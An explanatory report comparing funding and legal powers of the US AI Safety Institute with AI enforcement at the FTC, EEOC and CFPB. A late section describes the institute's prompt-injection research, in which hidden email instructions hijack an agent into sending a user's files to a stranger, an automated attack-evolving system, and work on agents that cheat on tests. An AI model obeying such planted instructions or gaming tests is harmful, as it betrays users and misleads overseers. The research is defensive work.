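# Funding for the US AI Safety Institute and AI enforcement capacity at the FTC, EEOC and CFPB

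## What the institute and the three agencies do, and why their budgets are compared

The US AI Safety Institute is a small federal office that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and writes voluntary guidance for companies. It cannot fine or sue anyone. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory of the Department of Commerce, and has had three names since the Biden administration announced it in November 2023. Three other federal agencies deal with AI as law enforcers, and all three can investigate companies and take them to court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) polices job discrimination, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) polices companies that lend money, collect debts or sell financial products.

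The budgets of the institute and the three agencies are compared because people disagree about priorities. Some researchers and advocates argue that concern about catastrophic AI risk, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help or a loss of human control over AI systems, draws resources away from people AI already harms. Others think work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms support each other. The institute is usually taken to represent the first kind of work and the agencies the second, though this division is less exact than it appears.

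### The institute and its three names

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute in the same week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them, work out ways of authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, dates the announcement to 1 November 2023 and lists "mitigating algorithmic discrimination" among the institute's specialties. Algorithmic discrimination is unfair treatment of a group by an automated system, such as a hiring program that marks down older applicants, and it falls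 within the responsibilities of the EEOC and the CFPB. The founding plan therefore did not limit the institute to catastrophic risk.

The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, as the institute's first director. Kelly said the first priority would be "executing the tasks assigned to NIST in President Biden's executive order", according to the Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers. The institute was based on that order and had no statute of its own, so a new president could change its job without asking Congress.

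President Trump's administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Announcing the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". A few days earlier, he had told an awards ceremony that the government would check models but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

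The Department of Commerce gave the renamed body six tasks, none of them about discrimination. It was to help industry write voluntary standards, and to sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for back doors in foreign systems, coordinate testing across the government, and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies.

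Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School argued that the change went beyond the name, and that the government was turning from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation and speed (Carvao, 2025). That description matches the tone of Lutnick's statement but fits the task list less well. The list still included testing whether AI models could help with biological and chemical weapons, the work closest to catastrophic risk, but no longer included the work closest to that of the enforcement agencies.

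The institute got its third name in autumn 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that an order of 29 September made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Less than two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some other offices were still writing "AI" in December. The institute's stated work barely changed. NIST's official web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six tasks of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

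A project from October 2026 illustrates the testing. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with the institute on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale ran about 30 leading models through the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models were generally about 50% accurate and the best reached roughly 67%. They also answered most of the time even when they had recognized that a question might be dangerous. Developers can use such a finding to fix the problem, but the institute cannot force them to. Under testing agreements that NIST (2026) announced in May, developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements support "voluntary product improvements".

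ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars, publishes the results and then prescribes national standards. The institute is responsible only for testing, and by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research. It also lacked a permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

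### The three enforcement agencies

None of the three agencies needed a new law to deal with AI. In the CFPB's April 2023 release, *Automated Systems and Advanced Technology Not an Excuse for Lawbreaking Behavior*, they and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division promised to apply their existing laws, which cover different areas, to automated systems.

The FTC dates from 1914 and has the widest reach. It acts against unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition across most of the economy, though banks are among the exceptions. If a company exaggerates what its AI product can do, the FTC can pursue it for deception under the same statute that applies to exaggerated claims about a diet pill. Unfairness covers conduct that injures consumers even if nobody has lied to them.

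The EEOC, which opened in 1965, enforces the federal laws against workplace discrimination based on traits such as race, sex, religion, age and disability. Most of its cases begin when a worker or job applicant files a complaint, known as a charge. The agency investigates, tries to reach a settlement, and may sue a private employer if that fails. AI makes filing a charge harder, because an applicant screened out by a program may never learn that a program was involved.

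Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, to enforce consumer finance law in one place. The bureau oversees mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and debt collection. Lenders must explain why they turn someone down, and in May 2022 the CFPB told them that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from doing so. The bureau is also concerned with digital marketing, because a firm that uses an algorithm to decide which customers see which loan offer can itself be subject to consumer finance law.

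A successful enforcement case ends in an order against one company or a payment by it, usually over conduct that has already affected someone. A model evaluation produces a measurement, often of a model that is not yet on sale, and other people decide what to do about the result. A budget table can show how much the government spends on each kind of work, but not which does more good per dollar.

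### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, has argued for putting present harms first. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from the book *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini (2023) points to systems that wrongly mark people as criminal suspects, robots in policing, and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians. Buolamwini writes that ranking hypothetical dangers above such harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This is close to a claim about budgets, but Buolamwini doesn't name an agency, sum or year in the passage. Buolamwini doesn't reject all work on lethal AI, and supports governments that want to ban autonomous weapons in the same text.

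Wrongful arrests and faulty pedestrian tracking are mainly the responsibility of courts, police departments and vehicle-safety regulators, so more money for the FTC, EEOC or CFPB would do little about them. A list from Buolamwini that Democracy Now! quoted in June 2023 is closer to the three agencies' work, as it includes mortgages, housing and workplace surveillance.

In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a "roadmap" for AI policy. It called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation and listed NIST among the agencies that would share in a research effort. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, criticized the roadmap's "lack of attention to the very real harms caused by AI". EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates published a reply, *Put the Public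 in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which warned that lawmaking led by industry would "exacerbate AI's ongoing harms" (quoted in Axios, 2024). These critics objected to the lack of attention to existing harms and to technology companies' influence on lawmaking, not to concern about catastrophe.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the roadmap's $32 billion. They feared that public spending on that scale would lead to further consolidation, and they asked for enforceable law instead. But they were objecting to research and development spending about 3,200 times the $10 million a year that the AI Safety Institute receives. Even if they are right, their argument leaves open whether funding the AI Safety Institute took anything from the enforcement agencies.

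The Biden administration's actions express the complementary view most clearly. The Department of Commerce put "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" in a single sentence of the institute's remit, in the same year that the enforcers promised to apply existing law to AI. Carvao also treats long-term risk and public accountability as parts of one vision, and says both compete with the race for innovation. Neither the administration nor Carvao makes a claim about budgets. The view also has a practical basis, because an enforcer who has to prove that a hiring program disadvantages older applicants needs reliable ways to measure what software does, and NIST's job is measurement.

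Both sides could be partly right, because two kinds of work can help each other and still compete for the same money. Buolamwini's remark applies to these four budgets only if the institute's money paid for work on catastrophic risk and the enforcers would otherwise have received some of that money. The first condition is only partly true, given the institute's founding remit, and the second depends on how Congress funds each body.

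### How the federal budget counts money and people

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. FY2023 ended on 30 September 2023, a month before Commerce announced the institute, so the institute had no FY2023 appropriation. In a table comparing its budget with those of the three agencies, its FY2023 cell is empty because a zero could be read as a decision by Congress not to fund it.

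An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum. An authorization sets up a program or permits a later appropriation for it, but doesn't itself provide money. In 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the institute a basis in statute and authorize $20 million a year for FY2027 through FY2032. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the institute for FY2026. Even if the bill became law, the institute could not spend the larger sum until Congress appropriated it.

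When Congress has not passed its spending bills by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally funds agencies at the previous year's level. Established agencies can operate under one for months, though they struggle to plan or hire. A new body is worse off because it has no previous year's funding to continue. The institute was set up under a continuing resolution, a month into FY2024, and Congress first set money aside for it in the full-year law that followed.

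Agencies measure staffing in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. Two people who each work half-time all year count as one FTE, and so do two full-time employees who both start on 1 April, halfway through the fiscal year. An agency that hires quickly can therefore have many more employees at the end of the fiscal year in September than its FTE figure suggests, and one that loses staff quickly can have far fewer.

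With these terms, the dispute reduces to two questions that records can answer. How do the institute's money, staff and legal powers compare with those of the FTC, the EEOC and the CFPB? And did the institute's money come from a pool that also funds the three enforcers, so that each dollar it received left a dollar less for them?

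## The 2023 joint statement that AI has no exemption from existing law

On 25 April 2023, six months before the Commerce Department announced the institute, the heads of the FTC, the EEOC, the CFPB and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division promised in a joint statement to apply existing law to AI. The statement provided no money, so the agencies would have to keep that promise with their existing staff and budgets.

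### What the four officials signed

Rohit Chopra of the CFPB, Kristen Clarke of the Civil Rights Division, Charlotte Burrows of the EEOC and Lina Khan of the FTC signed the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. It defined "automated systems" as any software or algorithm, including AI, that takes over routine work or supports someone's decision. This definition covers a simple formula for ranking job applicants as well as a large language model, so a company could not avoid it by arguing that its product wasn't really AI.

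Each agency cited the laws it already enforced. The CFPB cited the consumer finance laws, which forbid discrimination and unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and its 2022 circular on credit algorithms. The EEOC cited the laws against discrimination by employers, unions and employment agencies, and its advice on hiring software and disability. The FTC relied mainly on the FTC Act. It warned that a company might break that law by using tools with discriminatory effects, making unsupported claims about AI, or deploying AI before assessing the risks. The FTC had also forced companies to destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

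The Civil Rights Division enforces constitutional provisions and anti-discrimination statutes in education, criminal justice, employment, housing, lending and voting. Its main example in the joint statement was a statement of interest, a filing that gives a court the government's view of a case between other parties. In it, the division argued that the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination, applies to algorithms that screen tenants. In the Justice Department's press release, Clarke called the situation "an all hands on deck moment" and promised to investigate and challenge automated discrimination.

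The officials named three sources of discrimination in automated systems. The first is data. A hiring model trained on the records of a company that mostly hired men may favor men, and a model that isn't given an applicant's race may use a postal code as a proxy for it. The second is opacity, since many systems are "black boxes" that even their developers may not understand. The third is design and use, as when a developer builds a tool on false assumptions about its users or the procedure it will replace.

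Unlike the other two, opacity mostly hides discrimination that has some other cause. It also affects budgets most directly, because if neither the developer nor the rejected applicant can tell whether a system is fair, an agency needs people who can examine it themselves.

### The argument that the tool makes no difference

The line that made the statement famous, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books", comes from Khan's comments in the FTC's press release and does not appear in the statement itself. Chopra made a narrower claim in remarks quoted by ACA International (2023), a trade group for debt collectors, saying that "there is no exemption in our nation's civil rights laws for new technologies" that discriminate unlawfully. Khan used her line again that October at an FTC roundtable on generative AI, where, according to the law firm Mintz (2023), the commissioners all agreed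 that their long-standing powers covered certain uses of AI.

Existing law covers AI because these statutes prohibit certain conduct or outcomes, regardless of the tools a company uses. The FTC Act bans deceptive advertising whether a copywriter or a chatbot wrote it. An employer who rejects people for being over 60 breaks the law whether a manager reads the applications or a program ranks them. A company that acts on a program's output has still made the decision, so its existing legal duties apply.

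The lack of an exemption settles whether a law applies, but the agency must still prove a violation, which can be harder with software. A program has no motive, and the company running it may not know how it uses age or race. Where a law requires proof of intent, the agency may find no one who had that intent.

### A refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require lenders to explain why they refuse credit. The agency can enforce this duty without proving intent, or even discrimination.

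Suppose a lender refuses someone a car loan because its machine-learning model scored the application below the cut-off. The refusal is an "adverse action", as is closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit, and it entitles the applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B expressly treats failure to reach a qualifying score as an insufficient explanation.

The letter must give the principal reasons, and they must be factors that the model actually scored. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) uses the age of a car as an example. If the car's age counted heavily against the applicant, the lender must name it, even though the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain why the factor matters, but it can't tick the closest reason on a standard form if the real one isn't listed.

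If nobody at the lender can tell which factors lowered the score, some software can estimate them afterward, but the CFPB noted that such methods only approximate the model. The lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with more opaque models. A lender that cannot find the true reasons is not allowed to use the model for that decision, even though the law does not mention machine learning.

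Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit so that lenders would be less likely to discriminate and applicants could correct mistakes or improve their credit. Both purposes apply just as strongly when a model makes the decision.

### What the statement changed

The statement did not change the law, and Chopra and colleagues ended it with a note that it created no new rights or obligations and "is not enforceable". It contained no rule or penalty and gave the agencies no additional staff. The four agencies used it to declare a shared position and announce to companies that they intended to work together. The CFPB promised to cooperate closely with the other three and encouraged engineers and data scientists to report misconduct involving the algorithms they knew.

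An analysis on JD Supra, a website for legal commentary, concluded that the statement "does not break any new ground" and interpreted it as a tacit admission that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. The setting makes that interpretation plausible. O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that European lawmakers were negotiating new AI rules and that some people wanted similar laws in the United States. The American officials, however, stressed that many of the most harmful products might already be illegal.

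Other lawyers thought companies should still take the statement seriously. In *FTC, CFPB, DOJ, and EEOC Pledge Increased Focus on Discrimination in AI*, Kelley Drye agreed that the commitment was not new, but saw "concerted efforts" to enforce the law in a "methodical and coordinated manner". Manatt's *AI Has Captured the Attention of the U.S. Public—and Federal Enforcers* sorted the agencies' examples into housing, credit and employment and presented them as enforcement priorities. Companies often learn what regulators want from law-firm bulletins like these, so the statement did put them on notice.

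Both views seem partly right. The statement did not change companies' legal duties, but it gave any company that had expected regulators to ignore its software a reason to reconsider. That effect would last only if the agencies brought cases, which requires investigators, lawyers and people who understand the technology.

In April 2024, the departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor joined an expanded version of the statement. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) also added a second part of that department, the Consumer Protection Branch, which was investigating and prosecuting crimes involving generative AI, such as scams. The new version included the same note that it was not enforceable.

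### Disparate impact and the 2025 executive order

Disparate impact is a legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even without proof of intent. The law firm Taft, in *Executive Order 14281*, gives the example of an employer who requires every applicant to have a high school diploma, which may exclude more people from some groups than from others. The Supreme Court first recognized the theory in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress amended federal employment law to address it in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that employers are not liable if business necessity justifies the practice.

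Disparate impact theory suits AI cases unusually well. A hiring program might mark down applicants with gaps in their work history and so reject more women than men, even though nobody at the company planned that. Under disparate impact, an enforcer can compare the rejection rates and ask the employer to justify the criterion. Without the theory, the enforcer has to show that somebody meant to exclude women.

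On 23 April 2025, two years after the joint statement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Trump argued that the theory creates a "near insurmountable" presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, pushes businesses to balance their decisions by race, and therefore violates the Constitution. "Near insurmountable" seems exaggerated, since employers can defend a practice by showing that it is a business necessity. It is more plausible that some employers drop useful tests because they fear the cost of defending them.

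Trump told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations so far as they include disparate-impact liability, and named the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. The attorney general and the EEOC's chair had 45 days to review open investigations and lawsuits that relied on disparate-impact liability, as did the CFPB and the FTC for their own proceedings. Every agency had 90 days to review existing court settlements and injunctions. Trump cited the agencies' "limited enforcement resources" as one reason for the order.

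The order does not mention AI, but it restricts the kind of case that an enforcer would most naturally bring against a biased algorithm, and more funding would not lift that restriction. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC's enforcement plan still commits it to examining AI in hiring, while the order makes it hard to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally.

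But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, still prohibits disparate impact and covers AI hiring tools, as the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) points out. Private lawsuits can continue without the EEOC's help.

The administration then changed the lending regulation itself. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, where it had stood since 1977. The National Consumer Law Center reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the bureau now believes ECOA never covered disparate impact. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted lending programs designed for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig warned in *CFPB Final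 Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts might not accept the bureau's reading of the law.

The civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026 over its rule rolling back fair lending protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

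### The statement's standing in late 2026

None of the four agencies appears to have formally renounced the joint statement, but three have distanced themselves from it, the EEOC most of all. K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025) reports that the EEOC took down its AI guidance on 27 January 2025. When the National Law Review checked in March 2026, the page that had carried the joint statements was also gone. According to TechTarget, the EEOC attributed the removals to the cancellation of Biden-era orders on AI.

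The Justice Department kept its press release online under a banner marking it as archived and possibly outdated. The CFPB put a similar warning on *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*. The FTC's press release was still online in June 2026 with no such warning.

The CFPB also withdrew much of the guidance behind its part of the statement. In a May notice in the Federal Register (2025), acting director Russell Vought withdrew 67 documents, including the circular on credit algorithms but not the joint statement itself. He described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" and did not dispute that ECOA applies to algorithms. He also announced that the bureau would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require, partly because its work overlapped with that of the FTC, the Justice Department and others.

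The lender in the example still owes the applicant specific reasons, because ECOA and Regulation B require them and the 2026 rule did not change that. If the applicant receives accurate reasons but suspects that the model is biased, and there is no evidence of intent to discriminate, the CFPB will not pursue the case under ECOA. The applicant would have to persuade a court that the bureau has misread the law.

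## What the institute received from 2023 to 2026

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in FY2024, and the amount stayed the same in FY2025 and FY2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over those three years, the institute's name and tasks changed, and a new president took office. The institute has no account of its own, so NIST funds it from a research budget that also covers quantum computing, biotechnology and fire safety.

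| Fiscal year | Money for the institute | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | Up to $10 million | First appropriation, equal to the sum four senators had requested |
| FY2025 | $10 million | Full-year continuing resolution |
| FY2026 | "Up to $10,000,000" | Part of "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research |
| FY2027 | Undecided in early December 2026 | The president requested $27 million |

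### The first $10 million

The institute still had no appropriation on 5 January 2024, when four senators asked for $10 million to establish it (Office of Senator Young, 2024). Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell wrote to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, the leaders of the Senate subcommittee that drafts NIST's spending bill. The four senators described the institute as a "cost-effective" way to keep the American lead in AI while working with other countries on safety.

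The senators also described NIST's plans for the money. NIST would hire specialists in capability evaluation and in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. It would also help set up a joint research center on AI testing methods and support a consortium of companies and other organizations that would use those methods. The senators expected the institute to build on NIST's existing work, so the $10 million supplemented existing staff and laboratories. None of the plans dealt specifically with discrimination, although the institute's founding remit had included it.

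Congress agreed to the request, with a small change of wording. Chuck Schumer announced in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* that the FY2024 law provided "up to $10 million", which he called a "strong down payment". The words "up to" made $10 million a maximum, so NIST could have spent less. The four senators left those words out when they celebrated "$10 million in initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

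Both announcements suggested that more money would follow, but the institute got $10 million again in FY2025. Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution that year instead of finishing a regular spending bill for NIST, according to *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis by the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ.

The institute's workload still grew. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 recommended policies, over 25 of which named NIST, according to a NIST presentation (2026). The plan called for national security tests of AI models, studies of censorship in Chinese models and guidance for federal agencies that want to run their own evaluations. Six months later Congress kept the institute's FY2026 funding at $10 million.

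### A ceiling inside a floor

Congress sets aside the institute's money within Scientific and Technical Research and Services, the account that funds NIST's laboratories. Congress sets the account's total in the spending law and uses the explanatory statement to tell NIST how to divide it.

In the FY2026 statement, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for the institute. NIST could spend more than $55 million on this AI work, but no more than $10 million of it on the institute. It could also give the institute less, for example by spending $6 million on the institute and $49 million on the rest.

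The explanatory statement is not a statute, but Federal Budget IQ reports that the FY2026 law directed agencies to follow it, and that they needed the appropriations committees' approval before cutting a listed program or moving its money elsewhere. Those rules give good protection to a program with a minimum funding level. The institute had only a maximum, so the wording did not guarantee it any particular amount.

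The $55 million did not all go to the institute, although the institute is often credited with the whole amount. Almeida (2026), in the company blog post *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, described all of it as money for AI safety. Almeida divided it into $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and $45 million for other research, "including the AI Safety Institute's work on red-teaming". The center and the institute are the same body, so Almeida counted the institute twice.

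In a letter to the House appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 25 other organizations correctly described the funding as $55 million for NIST's AI work "with $10 million allocated to" the institute. They asked Congress to increase both amounts. The signatories included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. So at least some advocates on each side of the argument about priorities wanted the same budget line to grow.

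The mistake matters for that argument because NIST spends much of the other $45 million on more general questions. Its Information Technology Laboratory evaluates deepfakes and AI-generated text and code. The laboratory's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI program helps organizations judge the good and bad effects of systems they use. An enforcement agency examining hiring software would probably find this work more useful than a test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon. Counting the full $55 million as spending on catastrophic risk makes that side of the comparison more than five times too large.

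### Whether the money was new to NIST

A carve-out doesn't add money to the account it comes from. Unless Congress enlarges the account to cover the cost, NIST has to spend less on other research.

NIST's laboratories received $843.9 million in FY2026, $13.3 million less than the year before, even though the agency's research account rose from $857.2 million to $1,249.2 million. Of the new total, $405.3 million was for earmarks, projects that members of Congress had picked for particular recipients. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), co-written by the director of NIST's budget office, separates the earmarks from the laboratories' money. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the FY2026 spending bill as a rejection of President Trump's proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million.

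NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* breaks down the laboratory funding by subject. The amounts in the table below are in millions of dollars and exclude earmarks.

| Laboratory program | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, including the institute | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 |
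| Core measurement science and services | 388.8 | 332.0 | 284.7 |
| All other programs | 314.3 | 308.5 | 271.4 |
| Total | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |

In FY2026, funding for AI, quantum science and biotechnology rose by a combined $49.3 million, while funding for core measurement science fell by $56.8 million. NIST introduced these categories in its FY2027 request and sorted the earlier years into them afterward, so part of the shift may only reflect how programs were labeled. Congress still moved money from NIST's traditional work to more fashionable subjects while the total shrank slightly.

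The institute accounted for little of this change because its funding stayed at $10 million, about 1.2% of the laboratory funding in both years. In FY2026, quantum science alone received an increase of almost three times the institute's entire budget.

The president's FY2027 request would make the institute compete more directly with other NIST research for funding. It would add $16.1 million for the institute, the only NIST program to get an increase, and cut the laboratories as a whole by $114.7 million. Quantum science would lose everything it gained the year before, and biotechnology would end up below its FY2025 level.

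### Staff, unspent money and outside help

NIST's budget request gives staffing only for its AI program as a whole, and the institute accounts for only some of that staff. The program used 67 full-time equivalents in FY2025, and NIST expected it to use 82 in FY2026.

NIST's pay figures give a rough upper limit on how many people the institute could employ with its own money. For FY2026, NIST planned to spend about $81.5 million on pay and benefits for 343 FTEs across AI, quantum science and biotechnology, or roughly $238,000 each. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 42 people if the institute bought no computing power, equipment or outside research, so the real limit must have been lower.

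For FY2027 NIST asked for 34 more posts at the institute. Most are technical, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two "senior cyber offense" specialists, who would presumably test whether models can carry out attacks. NIST counts the 34 posts as only 25 FTEs because it assumes the time needed for hiring will leave them vacant for a quarter of the working year. Pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, a little under a third of the proposed increase. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment, outside services and communications.

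Recruiting staff could be as hard as finding the money. The highest salary on NIST's list is $169,279. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee in July 2026 that people who can evaluate AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted experts to serve temporary "tours of duty" at the institute and said this "does require resources".

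NIST's AI program also did not use all its money in FY2025. Congress provided $51 million, and NIST committed only $38.2 million to salaries, contracts and other costs. It carried the remainder into FY2026, when it planned to commit about $70 million, $14 million more than Congress had newly provided. NIST does not say how much of the unspent money belonged to the institute. Some shortages in NIST's AI work during FY2025 may therefore have come from slow hiring or contracting rather than from too little funding.

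NIST also received money from other agencies, but there is no sign that it went to the institute. The FY2025 accounts show $4.3 million from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and technology for the federal government. NIST recorded the purpose as IT modernization and did not connect the money with AI testing.

Outside expertise has helped the institute more. The institute leads a taskforce on AI and national security whose other members are the departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce gives the institute access to specialists in weapons, biology and cyberattacks whom it could not afford to employ. Their own agencies presumably pay them. The FTC, EEOC and CFPB are not members.

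Companies and researchers also contribute. Some leading AI developers give the institute access to models before and after release, and waive terms of service that forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards. Other agreements let the institute use private tests and data from organizations such as RAND, a policy research group, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. More than 290 organizations take part through its consortium. The institute's budget figures exclude the value of these contributions, so they understate the resources behind its tests. Developers that volunteer access can presumably withdraw it.

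### What the money bought

By March 2026 the institute was doing four kinds of testing, which NIST described to its outside advisory committee. It measured models' general abilities in programming, mathematics and reasoning. It worked with other agencies to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It examined new Chinese models soon after their release, and it tested how easily an attacker could take control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user.

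The institute's work on agents best shows what a small technical team can produce. An agent sorting a user's email has been hijacked if it obeys instructions hidden in a message, such as an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. To study this problem safely, the institute built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic documents. It published early results in January 2025 and released its improved testing code for others to use.

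The institute then automated the attacks. A fixed list of hostile instructions can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. The institute's system starts with a set of attacks, keeps those that work best, alters them and tries again. It measures how much effort an attacker needs to defeat each model. By this measure, leading Chinese models were considerably more vulnerable than American ones.

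The institute also published draft guidelines on running automated evaluations that other people can understand and repeat, and it studied how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores. It asked the public how to make agents secure and received about 400 replies.

This is a respectable amount of work for $10 million a year, though outside partners deserve part of the credit. The budget paid for more than work on catastrophic risk. The tests for chemical and biological weapons addressed that risk, but the study of hijacked email assistants is closer to ordinary computer security and protects people from losses they could suffer today. The comparisons with China serve an economic and political contest. NIST has not published how it divided the $10 million among these tasks, so the budget doesn't show how much went to preventing catastrophes.

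In the FY2027 request, about $11 million of the additional money would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST promised to publish eight reports on frontier models, the most advanced ones, in FY2027 with the increase, or four without it. From 2029, those numbers would rise to 12 and five.

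Published reports are an imperfect measure of the institute's output, because it also shares results confidentially with developers and security agencies. But NIST chose that measure, and the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. If that continues, the institute will miss even the lower target.

### The FY2027 request and the bills in Congress

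NIST's formal request would raise the institute's funding from $11 million to $27 million. Two months later, Gates and Szakal gave the new figure as $28 million. They seem to have added a $0.9 million inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work to the institute's increase. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for the hearing with Kratsios, lists the adjustment separately and also gives $27 million. The starting figure of $11 million is slightly more than the $10 million Congress had allowed, possibly also because of inflation or rounding.

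An increase of this size would be hard to fit into the bills before Congress. The House version would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, which is $118.5 million below FY2026 and even less than the president requested. The Senate version would provide $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which does not list the institute separately. The institute's share will depend on the explanatory statement to a final law. In early December 2026, a stopgap law was funding agencies until 11 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026), so the institute had not yet received any increase.

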